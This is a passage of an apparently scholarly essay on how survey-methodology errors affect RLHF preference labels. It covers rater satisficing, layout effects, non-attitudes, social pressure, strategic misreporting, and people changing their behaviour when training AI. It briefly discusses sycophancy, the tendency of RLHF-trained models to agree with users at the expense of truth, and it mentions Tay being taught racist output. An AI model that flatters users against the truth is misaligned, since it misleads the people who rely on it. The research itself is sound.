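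How much people are willing to share probably also depends on what they get in return. Beets, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for health*, asked 1,388 Dutch adults to imagine having a condition such as anaemia or an eating disorder and consulting a chatbot about it. Participants who saw more benefits in the chatbot were more willing to share health information with it, and those who saw more risks were less willing. The type of condition mattered less. The study measured intentions in imagined situations, and a medical chatbot offers advice in return for disclosure, whereas a survey usually offers only a small payment.

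An AI interviewer probably gets more admissions than a human interviewer, at least from people who type their answers and believe that nobody is listening. The virtual-human experiment and the older research on self-administration both support this. But the advantage could shrink if people start to assume that a company reads or keeps every chat.

It is harder to see why an AI interviewer would get more admissions than a web form. The form also has no human interviewer, and it gives respondents no personality to please and no room to mention an employer's name. The AI's main advantage is that it can clear up misunderstandings or ask for explanations. For now, it is probably safer to put sensitive questions on a fixed form that people fill in silently and let the AI ask the rest.

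## What a preference label measures and how its bias reaches the model

Raters already answer on a screen without an interviewer, which should remove much of the pressure to please a listener. But people can still give poor answers in private because they are bored, the layout steers them, or they don't care which reply wins.

### Labelling as a kind of survey

In *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue that labelling tasks are similar enough to surveys to suffer from the same errors. A rater goes through the same four steps as a survey respondent, from working out what a word such as "helpful" means to choosing an option on the screen. The rater may satisfice at any step, settling for an answer that is good enough. Survey respondents who satisfice skip the instructions, tick the first reasonable option or say yes to everything.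 Some learn that a "yes" brings follow-up questions and start saying "no".

A survey asks many different questions, mostly about the respondent, to estimate something about a population, whereas a labelling task asks the same few questions about one item after another so that a model can learn to predict the answers for unlabelled items. In *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) suggest that this repetition may make labellers even more prone to fatigue and boredom than survey respondents.

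In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested whether the layout of a labeling task affects the labels. They randomly assigned 917 American raters to five versions of a task that asked whether tweets contained offensive language, hate speech, both or neither. Each version used the same 3,000 tweets and collected three labels per tweet.

| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
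|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds, as one would expect if people tick one box and move on. Raters who went through the whole batch twice applied the second label less often than raters who started with that label, perhaps because they were tired. An earlier experiment that Kern and colleagues describe found a larger order effect, with raters labelling 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

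Kern and colleagues then trained a small language model on each set of labels and tested it on tweets it hadn't seen. With only the screens changed, the model's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to positive and negative cases, varied modestly, from 77% to 80% for offensive language and from 68% to 70% for hate speech.

Raters using the two-screen layout label more content as hate speech, but that doesn't necessarily make their labels more accurate, just as more admissions of drug use don't necessarily mean more honest answers. The test labels came from the same kinds of raters using the same five layouts, so "accuracy" here means agreement with other raters.

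A "don't know" button lets raters with no opinion say so instead of picking a label. In one experiment that Eckman, Plank and Kreuter cite, raters used it for fewer than 3% of their answers, and the other labels hardly changed. So the button didn't encourage laziness, but it probably didn't prevent many labels from raters with no opinion either.

Replacing people with AI doesn't remove the problem. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) had seven language models label the same 3,000 tweets under 12 task designs, and their labels depended on the design too.

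### Ratings, choices and the wording of the question

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, studied a task closer to RLHF than deciding whether a tweet is hateful. They had 33 computer science students label 720 pairs of replies from an Anthropic dataset, with two students per pair. Each student scored each reply on its own from 1 to 5 and, at another time, chose the better of the two or said they had no preference.

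The students' scores and choices gave the same result 60% of the time. In another 28% of cases, one format gave a tie and the other a winner, and in the remaining 12% the two formats gave opposite winners. So the format affected whether a student showed a preference more often than it reversed one. The pairs that students disagreed about strongly were also mostly different in the two formats.

*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports more inconsistency, with people's ratings and rankings disagreeing in 58% of comparisons. Such figures may depend heavily on how researchers treat ties.

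Wording can matter even when the format stays the same. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of clips from a simple driving game in which a vehicle collects coins and heads for a goal. A viewer could prefer the clip where the vehicle scored more points or the one where it made better decisions. Changing only the question moved people's choices towards the criterion the researchers wanted, though the effect was significant for only some criteria and settings. This ambiguity doesn't usually arise when raters compare replies to a single prompt, but they may still interpret a word like "helpful" differently, with one taking it to mean informative and another emotionally supportive.

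### One person, one reply, two scores

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, ask whether raters have preferences to report in the first place. They draw on a long line of research that includes Philip Converse's 1964 study of political opinion, which found that people asked the same question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. They divide raters' responses into four categories:

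- A *non-attitude* is an answer with no preference behind it. Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude such answers or give them less weight.
- A *constructed preference* is one the rater assembles on the spot from whatever stands out, so a different feature may win next time. It contains some information, and a better question might get more.
- A *measurement artefact* comes from a failure of the task, such as a misread scale. The remedy is to fix the task or screen the raters.
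- A *genuine preference* reflects the rater's own values or tastes, even if they are still forming. These are the answers to train on.

They looked for these categories in two existing datasets. The first, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), contains 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. Participants wrote their own prompts and rated up to four replies at a time on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100 but did not show participants the number.

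Ghafouri and colleagues found 136 cases in PRISM where someone gave scores at least 15 points apart to what looked like near-duplicates. Only 65 of these involved identical prompts and replies, and in 44 of those the model was also the same. They classified those 44 by hand.

| Category | Cases | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 57% | A standard reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
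| Constructed preference | 14 | 32% | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | 9% | A reply that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 2% | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

Ghafouri and colleagues selected these 44 cases because the scores had changed a lot, so the 57% is not an estimate of how many PRISM ratings, or preference labels in general, are non-attitudes.

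The classification also required judgment. The researchers asked whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about the content, and decided that nobody could hold one about a greeting. They therefore classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes. They take the close match between content type and category as some support for their scheme, but their coding rules nearly guarantee that match.

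PRISM's design may also explain some of the changes. The same reply to "Hello" might deserve 10 beside three warmer greetings and 100 beside three broken ones. Participants also had a reason to exaggerate, because the model with the highest score continued the conversation. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the slider adds some noise to each person's scores. RLHF usually uses only the order of the replies, so a score can move by 40 points without changing any preference label.

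### Different wording, different harm

The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was on a scale from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of prompts with similar meanings and judged three of the pairs to be equivalent. Of the 281 pairs of ratings for those three, 16.7% differed by more than 30 points.

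The rate was 24% for two prompts about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 22% for two about reverse-engineering an app, and 5% for two about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. One person scored one reactor prompt 100 and the other 0.

It is debatable whether the prompts are equivalent. One reactor prompt asks how to "rapidly increase reactivity, ignoring alarms", while the other asks for a plan to "maximize reactor power output" while suppressing automatic shutdown. A rater might reasonably see sabotage in the first and reckless management in the second. A gap of 100 points is still hard to defend, but some of the smaller gaps may reflect a real difference in what the wording implies about the person asking. One researcher made these judgments, and with only three pairs, a dispute over one changes the result considerably.

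In the other four pairs, one prompt seemed clearly worse, such as a more graphic request for a story about hurting a cat. In 7.9% of ratings on these pairs, the rater scored the milder prompt as more harmful by over 15 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues also measured each rater's consistency by comparing how much the person's scores varied within a theme, such as child harm, with how much they varied across random sets of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. The researchers then simulated panels of five raters, labeling a prompt "harmful" if most of its scores were above 50. They report that filtering out the inconsistent raters flips the majority label for 18.6% of prompts.

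Their appendix suggests a smaller effect. In it, 17 prompts flip when only the consistent half votes, and 11 flip when only the inconsistent half votes. These are 11% and 7% of the 150 prompts, and only their sum comes to about 18.6%. Removing the inconsistent raters therefore seems to change about one label in nine. An ordinary dataset would probably change less, because PluriHarms contains many borderline prompts by design, and these flip easily.

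A more basic problem with this measure of consistency is that a theme can contain both harmless and terrible prompts. Someone who gives 90 to everything that mentions children counts as consistent, while someone who gives 10 to a question about spotting abuse and 95 to a request for help committing it counts as inconsistent. The second person may be reading more carefully. This difference in reading could also explain part of the 13-point gap, because people who react to the topic alone will score many innocent prompts as harmful.

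### How Ghafouri and colleagues answer their critics

Carelessness alone is unlikely to explain these raters' inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and rate clear cases sensibly, and that they vary with wording and content. However, a person can pass an attention check and still click through a greeting without thinking.

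*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives a different kind of evidence that raters are not strongly committed to their choices. Fifty people chose between pairs of AI replies and then explained each choice. Four times per person, the explanation page secretly swapped in the reply that person had rejected. Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps. One praised the substituted reply as "specific and accurate" although it called Lucifer a planet.

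This shows that people can readily defend a choice they didn't make, but not that they would choose differently if they saw both replies again, as the page gave them no chance to compare. About 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, so a few may have noticed one without objecting.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that critics can't rely on averaging over many labels to remove errors that depend on wording or favor one direction, as they believe errors in the harm ratings do. They seem right about errors that favor one direction, but random clicks on greetings should mostly cancel out, and those clicks matter little anyway.

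A more technical objection is that better statistical models could account for the inconsistency. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) develops a model that separates labelling error from real differences between raters, and includes a test of whether a task behaves as if it has one right answer. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such tools exist but argue that the categories need different treatment. A better model of the noise can't recover information about a rater's values from an answer that contains none.

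They answer the complaint that checking costs too much by saying that developers could repeat only a small share of items, which they estimate would add 5% to 10% to the cost of routine labelling. They also respond to the suggestion that human feedback is becoming less important, saying that it remains central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

Their biggest concessions are that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality probably reflect stable preferences, and that nobody knows how common the failures are in commercial data. They also leave open whether filtering raters would produce a better reward model.

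### False reports, empty reports and sincere mistakes

A developer who finds a bad label could be looking at any of three faults, which call for different remedies.

| Fault | Example | Would the rater choose the same way again? | Would privacy help? | What else might help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False report of a real preference | A rater enjoys a crude joke but picks the tame one because the employer can see the choice | Probably | Yes, if the rater believes in it | Removing the penalty for an awkward choice |
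| Report with no preference behind it | A rater sees no difference between two greetings and clicks one | Often not | No | Allowing ties, repeating some items |
| Sincere preference for a bad output | A rater likes a confident answer and doesn't notice that it is wrong | Probably | No | Checking facts, using expert raters |

Research on survey modes is mainly relevant to false reports. Privacy can remove a reason for hiding a preference, but it can't help raters who have no preference or who don't know that a confident answer is wrong. It might make empty reports more common, if raters put in less effort when nobody is watching.

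The tests that Ghafouri and colleagues propose are better at detecting answers with no real preference behind them than answers that misstate a preference. A rater who always hides a taste for crude jokes will pass every consistency check. Embarrassment may likewise explain why the girls in Kisumu so rarely contradicted themselves in front of an interviewer.

When a rater sincerely prefers a bad output, the label correctly records what the rater liked, but that preference is a poor guide to how the model should behave. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes evidence from existing preference data that people are more likely to choose replies that match the user's views. Training on such choices can encourage sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth.

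### How a shared bias enters the reward model

An example with invented numbers shows what happens to a false report after a developer collects it. Suppose a user asks for a joke about funerals. Reply A is tame, and reply B is crude but funnier. Raters privately think B is better by half a point on the reward model's scale, so r(A) − r(B) = −0.5. If they report this honestly, then under the Bradley–Terry formula they choose A with probability σ(−0.5), or about 38%.

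Now suppose that every rater wants to seem respectable and adds a bonus b to the more presentable reply. The formula becomes

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + b)

With b = 1, this is σ(0.5), or 62%. The raters' private opinions haven't changed, but A now wins most comparisons.

The training algorithm receives only the choices. To reproduce the 62%, it has to put A half a point ahead of B. If the same thing happens across many prompts, and the reward model can recognise presentable replies, it learns

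learned score = r + b for a presentable reply, and r for any other

Collecting more labels makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. The observed share for A would usually fall between about 53% and 72% with 100 independent labels, and between about 61% and 63% with 10,000. As the number of labels grows, the share approaches 62% instead of the correct 38%.

Random answers shrink the learned difference between A and B, but they don't reverse the order as a shared bias can. Suppose there is no bonus, but 30% of raters have no preference and flip a coin. A then wins 0.7 × 38% + 0.3 × 50%, or about 41% of the time. The learned difference shrinks from −0.5 to about −0.35, but B stays ahead.

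Empty reports aren't always random, however. If raters with no opinion tend to pick the longer reply, length gets a bonus just as presentability did. Individual quirks are less dangerous, because a rater who favours crude replies partly offsets one who avoids them. The bias depends on how many raters lean the same way. If only half of them added the bonus in the funeral example, A and B would tie.

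The usual quality check wouldn't catch the bias. Developers often test a reward model by how well it predicts labels they held back from training, but those labels contain the same bonus. The biased reward model predicts A and matches 62% of them, while one that had learned the raters' private opinions would predict B and match only 38%.

Training the language model then enlarges the error. Developers commonly limit how far the model can move from its starting point with a penalty whose strength is β. If the model began equally likely to produce A or B, and these were its only options, the best policy under that penalty would produce A with probability

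σ((learned score of A − learned score of B) / β)

With β = 0.1, a 62 to 38 split in the labels gives the trained model a probability of σ(5), or more than 99%, of producing the favoured response rather than the other. Training on the raters' private opinions would have made that probability σ(−5), or less than 1%.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that, to a first approximation, training makes a model more sycophantic when the learned reward is higher on average for replies that endorse the user's belief than for replies that don't. They also work out when a bias among raters produces such a gap. In their computational experiments, gaps were common and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration they considered.

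Wu's experiments show that damage to preference labels can be hard to notice. Randomly reversing 10% of the labels in a public dataset lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Wu also had reward models pick the best of up to 64 replies. When half of the training labels were randomly reversed, the model's picks scored no better than chance under a reward model trained on the original labels. Yet the scores the damaged model gave its own picks kept rising as it had more replies to choose from. Since Wu used the original labels as the standard, this test couldn't have revealed any bias that the original raters shared.

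Errors on close calls did the most harm. The reward model lost nearly all its signal when Wu reversed the 30% of labels where the two replies had the most similar scores, but kept most of it when Wu reversed the 30% with the clearest winners. Raters presumably guess most often on close calls, but guessing would reverse only about half of those labels, so Wu's test is harsher than actual guessing.

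Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward of replies that agree with the user by just enough to stop sycophancy from increasing. In the funeral example, the equivalent would be to subtract b from the reward of presentable replies. A developer can check whether a reply agrees with a user's stated belief, but to estimate b, they would need to know how the same raters would have chosen if they hadn't cared what anyone thought of them.

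## How raters respond to being watched, paid and told they are training AI

Raters usually work alone, but each label goes to a company that can compare it with another rater's, reject it or stop sending the rater work. Many raters also know that their labels will help train a model.

### Who can see a rater's choice

In the terms of the social reference theory, raters have at least five possible referents, or audiences.

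| Audience | Can it learn the label? | What the rater may think it wants | Possible cost of a different label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor who checks quality | Yes | The label that other raters chose | A warning, or removal from the project |
| Platform or vendor that pays | Yes | Fast work that the client will accept | Unpaid work, fewer tasks |
| AI developer | Yes | Safe, polite replies that fit the instructions | Loss of future work, usually through the vendor |
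| Public | Rarely, unless the developer publishes the data | Replies that are good for users | Almost none for the rater |
| Chatbot | It may receive the rating during a live chat | Praise | Slight awkwardness, perhaps worse replies later |

The auditor is probably the most important of these, because a check on agreement can penalise an honest rater with unusual tastes. Suppose a company drops raters who match the majority on fewer than 75% of pairs. One rater matches it on 80% of ordinary pairs but only 30% of jokes, which make up a fifth of the work. Her overall score is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%, so she loses the job. If she instead guesses which joke other people will like, and is right 70% of the time, her score rises to 78% and she keeps it. The company sees more agreement and may well conclude that its labels have improved.

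*Annotator in the Loop* (2024), a case study of people labelling online text, warns that a standard agreement statistic measures how well a rater aligns with others, not how good the labels are. The raters met weekly to discuss examples and found the meetings helpful in deciding how to interpret the text. Such meetings can clear up misunderstood instructions, but they also expose raters to their colleagues' opinions. The case study can't show how much of the meetings' influence came from clarification and how much from pressure to conform.

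Payment gives raters a more concrete reason to please than most survey respondents have. A survey respondent usually gets the same small payment whatever they say about a sensitive topic such as marijuana. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) lists Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Scale AI among the services researchers have used to recruit raters. On Mechanical Turk, clients can reject work without paying for it, and each rejection lowers the worker's approval rate, which many clients use to decide who may take their tasks.

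Money can also reverse the usual effect of privacy, making people less honest in private. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) mentions an experiment in which people were more likely to cheat on a coin-tossing task when they reported the result to a machine than when they reported it to a person. Removing the listener takes away the embarrassment that leads some people to lie, but it may also take away what kept them from lying for money. A rater alone at home might therefore be more willing to admit to liking a crude joke, but also more willing to claim to have read two long replies after skimming both.

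The developer is a more complicated case because it often tells raters what it wants. A rater who prefers the rude reply but follows an instruction to choose the more polite one is doing the job correctly. Raters misreport when they are asked for their own opinion but give the one the developer would probably like.

The remaining two audiences, the public and the AI itself, have little power over raters. The public rarely sees which rater made which choice. The evidence that people are polite to computers is weak, but someone who rates replies during a conversation may have a practical reason to exaggerate if the ratings affect the rest of the conversation.

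As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have varied who could see raters' preference labels and compared the resulting labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* argues that the same rater may judge differently under different working conditions, which is a reason to run such an experiment but doesn't replace it. A developer could tell a random half of its raters that an auditor will read their individual choices, and tell the rest that auditors will see only totals. It could then compare how often each half picks the reply that would be awkward to defend.

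The closest evidence comes from academic peer review, where people also judge other people's text and may worry about what colleagues think. *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other* (2024) reports an experiment at a 2022 AI conference that hid reviewers' identities from one another in some discussions. In a survey, 159 reviewers and senior reviewers rated their preference from −2 (strongly prefer names shown) to 2 (strongly prefer names hidden). The average was 0.35, with a margin of error of about 0.2 either way, which is a slight preference for anonymity. That suggests some of them felt watched by their peers, but it doesn't prove that anyone judged papers differently when names were shown.

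### Teaching an AI to make fair offers

There is much better evidence on what people do when they know they are training an AI. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers below about 30% of the total.

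Participants played the responder and received offers from an AI or another person. The researchers told some of them that their choices would train an AI to make offers, and told the others nothing about training. In all five experiments, people who thought they were training the AI changed their choices in a way that would teach it to be fair. WashU's account of the research, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, reports roughly 200 to 300 people in each experiment.

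The 2023 paper by the same researchers describes two experiments of this kind. In one, 213 people recruited online each played 24 rounds, with offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, of which the researchers counted $1 to $3 as unfair. The training group expected to face the AI in a later session, and saw a webcam icon and the words "Offer used to train AI" as a reminder. They rejected more unfair offers than the control group did, but treated fair offers the same way. The other experiment, with about 335 people, added a group who knew that other participants would face the AI but they never would.

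Treiman and colleagues plot the rejection rates in that paper but don't state the percentages. Their test statistics and group sizes still imply roughly how many standard deviations apart the groups were.

| Training group | People | Extra rejection of unfair offers, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, would meet the AI | 110 | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Experiment 2, would meet the AI | 127 | 0.62 standard deviations |
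| Experiment 2, only others would meet the AI | 107 | 0.69 standard deviations |

Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The hope of getting better offers later can't explain the change, because the two training groups in the second experiment did not differ significantly. TRIADS, the Washington University institute that funded the work, describes a further version in which nobody in the study would ever encounter the AI, and the results were much the same.

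Participants gave up very little by rejecting offers in the 2023 experiments. Their bonus was 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round, so an offer of $3 was worth 15 cents, and only if that round was chosen. Assuming each amount appeared equally often, someone who rejected all 12 unfair offers lost about 5 cents on average. People might reject fewer unfair offers if a week's wages were at stake. Treiman and colleagues cite studies in which people accepted more unfair offers when the sums were larger.

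The webcam icon might also have made people feel watched. GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*, a reprinted newspaper report, says that people still gave up money to make the AI fairer after the researchers removed the icon. The researchers also received every choice in every group, so the control group had no more privacy than the training group. The change therefore seems to come from what people thought their answers would be used for.

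The change also outlasted the training. When participants came back two or three days later, the researchers told them they were no longer training an AI. Those who had trained one in the first session, which lasted only about five minutes, still played as they had before. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new behaviour had become a habit. Participants may also simply have remembered how they had played and wanted to be consistent, and a gap of a few days can't show whether the effect would last a month.

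If professional raters respond the same way, a developer could not restore their ordinary behaviour just by telling them that their current labels won't be used for training. But nobody has tested this on them. Professional raters may make thousands of choices, and they probably think about the purpose of each one much less than someone playing 24 rounds with a reminder on the screen.

### Whether people plan the change

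In the early experiments, participants might have rejected a low offer, such as $2, either to make the AI offer them more next time or because they found it unfair. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, separated these motives by changing what the AI would learn. In three experiments, some participants trained an AI to *respond* to proposals that they or other participants would make in a later session.

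In this version, a player who wants to earn the most should accept $2 out of $10. The player gets $2 now and teaches the AI to accept low offers. If the same player later proposes the splits, they can offer the AI $2 and keep $8. Participants still rejected unfair offers, which suggests that they relied more on intuition about fairness than on a plan to maximise their earnings.

The experiments rule out one kind of plan, but participants could still have deliberately decided that an AI should refuse bad deals on principle. The researchers did not ask participants in the 2024 experiments about their motives. Wouter Kool, one of the three researchers, told WashU that the setting may just have brought out a natural tendency to reject offers that seem unfair, and that people "may not really be thinking about the future consequences."

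*Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) studied people whose decisions about money trained an algorithm that would affect a later group of participants. Knowing this made people behave more generously, but only when the algorithm's choices might also harm them. The ultimatum game experiment found less self-interest, since people who would never meet the AI changed their behavior as much as those who would.

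The difference may come from the games themselves. An equal split costs the giver real money and benefits a stranger, while rejecting a low offer costs a few cents and gives the immediate satisfaction of punishing whoever made it. The ultimatum game may therefore make people look more willing to sacrifice for future users than they would be in other settings.

### One button, two questions

The people who trained the AI may not have misreported their preferences, because training can change what a responder is deciding. In an ordinary ultimatum game, a responder offered $2 out of $10 decides whether they would rather have the $2 or see the proposer get nothing. In the training version, they may also be deciding whether an AI should learn to make such offers. Someone could sincerely accept the money in the first situation and reject it in the second.

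A preference label has the same ambiguity because it doesn't record whether the rater chose the reply they enjoyed more or the one they think a model should give to everybody. These are often the same reply, but a rater may laugh at a cruel joke and still not want a chatbot to tell it to a stranger.

Treiman and colleagues take ordinary play as the standard and treat the change as a problem for algorithms that try to learn people's unbiased preferences. That makes sense if the algorithm is supposed to predict how people will behave. Lauren Treiman, the lead researcher, gave GovTech the example of people who drive especially carefully because they are training a self-driving car. In St. Louis, where drivers often run short yellow lights, a car that learned only from their best driving might be more dangerous. For a chatbot's manners, however, the better target may be what people think it *should*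 do. Telling raters whether to answer based on how they would behave or how the chatbot should behave would remove some of the ambiguity.

People kept rejecting low offers after the training was over, which makes the sincere interpretation harder to accept in full. If they had rejected those offers only because they were answering a question about the AI, they should have gone back to accepting them. Thinking about fairness may have changed their minds, in which case the later answers were sincere too. Or they may have stopped thinking about it at all, as the researchers imply when they discuss habit.

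### Exaggerating to move the average

A rater who wants to influence the outcome may also give an answer that is false on any interpretation. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate this with three people who score a reply from 0 to 10. Two give it a 6. The third thinks it deserves a 3, so the honest average is (6 + 6 + 3) / 3 = 5. If the third person reports 0 instead, the average falls to 4, which is closer to the 3 they consider right. (The median would stay at 6 either way.)

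To bring the average down to 3, this rater would have to report −3, which the scale doesn't allow. A dishonest rater also has less influence over the average as the group grows. With n raters, reporting 0 instead of 3 lowers the average by 3/n, which is 1 point in a group of three but only 0.03 points in a group of 100.

When opposing groups of raters exaggerate their scores, the exaggerations may not cancel out. Suppose 40 people think a reply deserves a 3 and 60 think it deserves a 6. Their honest scores average 4.8. If the first group reports 0 and the second reports 10, the average rises to 6.0, and the scores no longer show how strongly people felt.

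In most RLHF, raters choose between two replies, so they can't exaggerate a single answer. They can still gain by lying when there are more than two replies to rank. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that standard RLHF implicitly combines preferences by the Borda count, a voting rule that in effect gives a reply one point each time a rater prefers it to another.

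In a hypothetical example, five raters compare replies A, B and C in every possible pair. Three rank them B, A, C and the other two rank them A, B, C.

| | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| The two who like A best say that C beats B | 7 | 6 | 2 |

The two raters lied about only one of their three comparisons, and it didn't involve the reply they wanted to win. Their lies moved two points from B to C, and A came first.

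Kleine Buening and colleagues call a method strategyproof if no rater can do better by misreporting. They prove that two recent RLHF methods designed for raters with conflicting preferences are not strategyproof. With one of the methods, a single strategic rater can make the resulting model almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. In their example, a rater who disagrees with everyone else gains influence by pretending to care a lot about a feature that matters to nobody. The example is constructed, and a real rater would need to know a lot about the other raters and the algorithm to exploit this weakness.

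*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) is more reassuring. It shows that under certain conditions ordinary pooled RLHF has the same average effect as a "random dictatorship", which picks one participant at random and follows that person's preferences. Lying can't help under such a rule, because a participant's answers matter only if that participant is picked, and then a lie would make the model follow the wrong preferences.

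The equivalence with a random dictatorship holds only under fairly demanding conditions. Raters must always choose the option they prefer, without random error, and each rater's share of the labels must be the same for every kind of question. The model must also match the raters' proportions, so that if 70% of them prefer A, it produces A about 70% of the time. Developers usually train further than that, which turns a modest majority among raters into a near certainty in the model, and the equivalence no longer holds.

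Raters' lack of knowledge probably protects developers from manipulated feedback more than any theorem does. Conitzer and colleagues note that people have less incentive to manipulate a vote when they don't know how others will vote or which rule will combine the votes, though they warn against relying on this. Paid raters seldom know either of these things, but members of an online community who agree to flood a chatbot with thumbs-down ratings can manipulate the feedback without knowing much.

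Ordinary users try to steer algorithms. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants using a music recommender behaved significantly differently depending on what researchers told them about how it worked and whether they would get personalised recommendations. Even older participants, who might be expected to be naive about such systems, adapted their behaviour. Some people said they tried to help the algorithm on the platforms they normally used, while others said they tried to hide information from it.

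Some people who train an AI don't want it to be fair. Treiman and colleagues give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter conversations in 2016. Users deliberately taught it to produce racist, sexist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

### Liking to be agreed with

Raters may choose replies that agree with them because they sincerely find those replies more convincing, rather than to influence anything or please anyone. Someone who thinks a diet works may be more convinced by the reply that praises it, and would choose that reply even if nobody were watching or paying them and their choice would not be used to train an AI.

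A rater can reasonably prefer the reply that matches her own view. If she is right about 80% of the questions on which two replies disagree, she will pick the accurate one 80% of the time. But she will pick the inaccurate reply whenever she is mistaken, which is also when a user with the same belief most needs the model to disagree.

Telling raters about the training might improve these labels. In the ultimatum game, people gave up a small reward to make an AI behave better towards others. An agreeable reply is also a small reward, and a rater who keeps other users in mind may be more willing to choose a reply that corrects her. But knowing about the training could have the opposite effect on a rater who is sure of her opinion and wants other users to hear it. Treiman and colleagues raise the possibility that doctors would train an AI to confirm their own diagnoses, and these doctors would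 probably believe they were teaching it correct medicine.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by telling only some raters that their labels will train a model, then comparing how often each group chooses a flattering but inaccurate reply. The ultimatum-game experiments can't separate them, because players can easily see that a low offer is unfair, while raters who hold a false belief can't see that a reply agreeing with it is wrong.

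### Labels that a chatbot chose

A rater can also paste both replies into a chatbot and copy its verdict. Earning a fixed amount per comparison gives raters a reason to do this, and working alone at home makes it easy. The developer then records a model's judgment as a person's, and pays human rates for AI feedback it could have bought much more cheaply. It also doesn't know which model was used or what instructions that model had.

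The usual quality checks may not catch raters who use a chatbot to choose their labels. Style can reveal that a chatbot wrote an answer, but a preference label is a single click. A chatbot's choices may well agree with the majority, follow the instructions and stay the same when a question is repeated, so a rater who relies on one could score better on these checks than a careful person with unusual tastes. If several raters use the same chatbot, their agreement will rise while the number of independent opinions falls.

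Fast answers to long comparisons are a warning sign that a rater is using a chatbot, but raters who click at random are also fast, and chatbot users can wait before clicking. Developers can watch raters work or record their screens, but this would bring back the observer that self-administration removed, and honest raters might then become more careful about which jokes they admit to liking.

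## Asking the public what it wants from AI

A preference label doesn't show whether the rater was choosing a reply for themselves or judging how chatbots should treat everybody. Developers can avoid this ambiguity by asking people directly how an AI should behave, which researchers call value elicitation. They have done so through votes, guided conversations and open interviews. People usually answer alone at a screen, but they may know that an AI company wants the answers, and the company sometimes uses its own product to ask the questions.

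### Voting on a chatbot's rules

Constitutional AI is a form of AI feedback in which a language model compares outputs against a written list of principles, called a constitution. Developers normally write the constitution themselves. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had members of the public write one.

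1. A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.
2. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about how an AI should behave. After 30 votes, they could add statements for others to vote on. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with.
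3. Participants submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests that training couldn't meet, such as a rule that the AI should report crimes. This left 275.
4. Software sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and the researchers kept the statements that had strong support in both.
5. The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."
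6. They trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same.

To choose the statements in step 4, they multiplied the two groups' levels of agreement:

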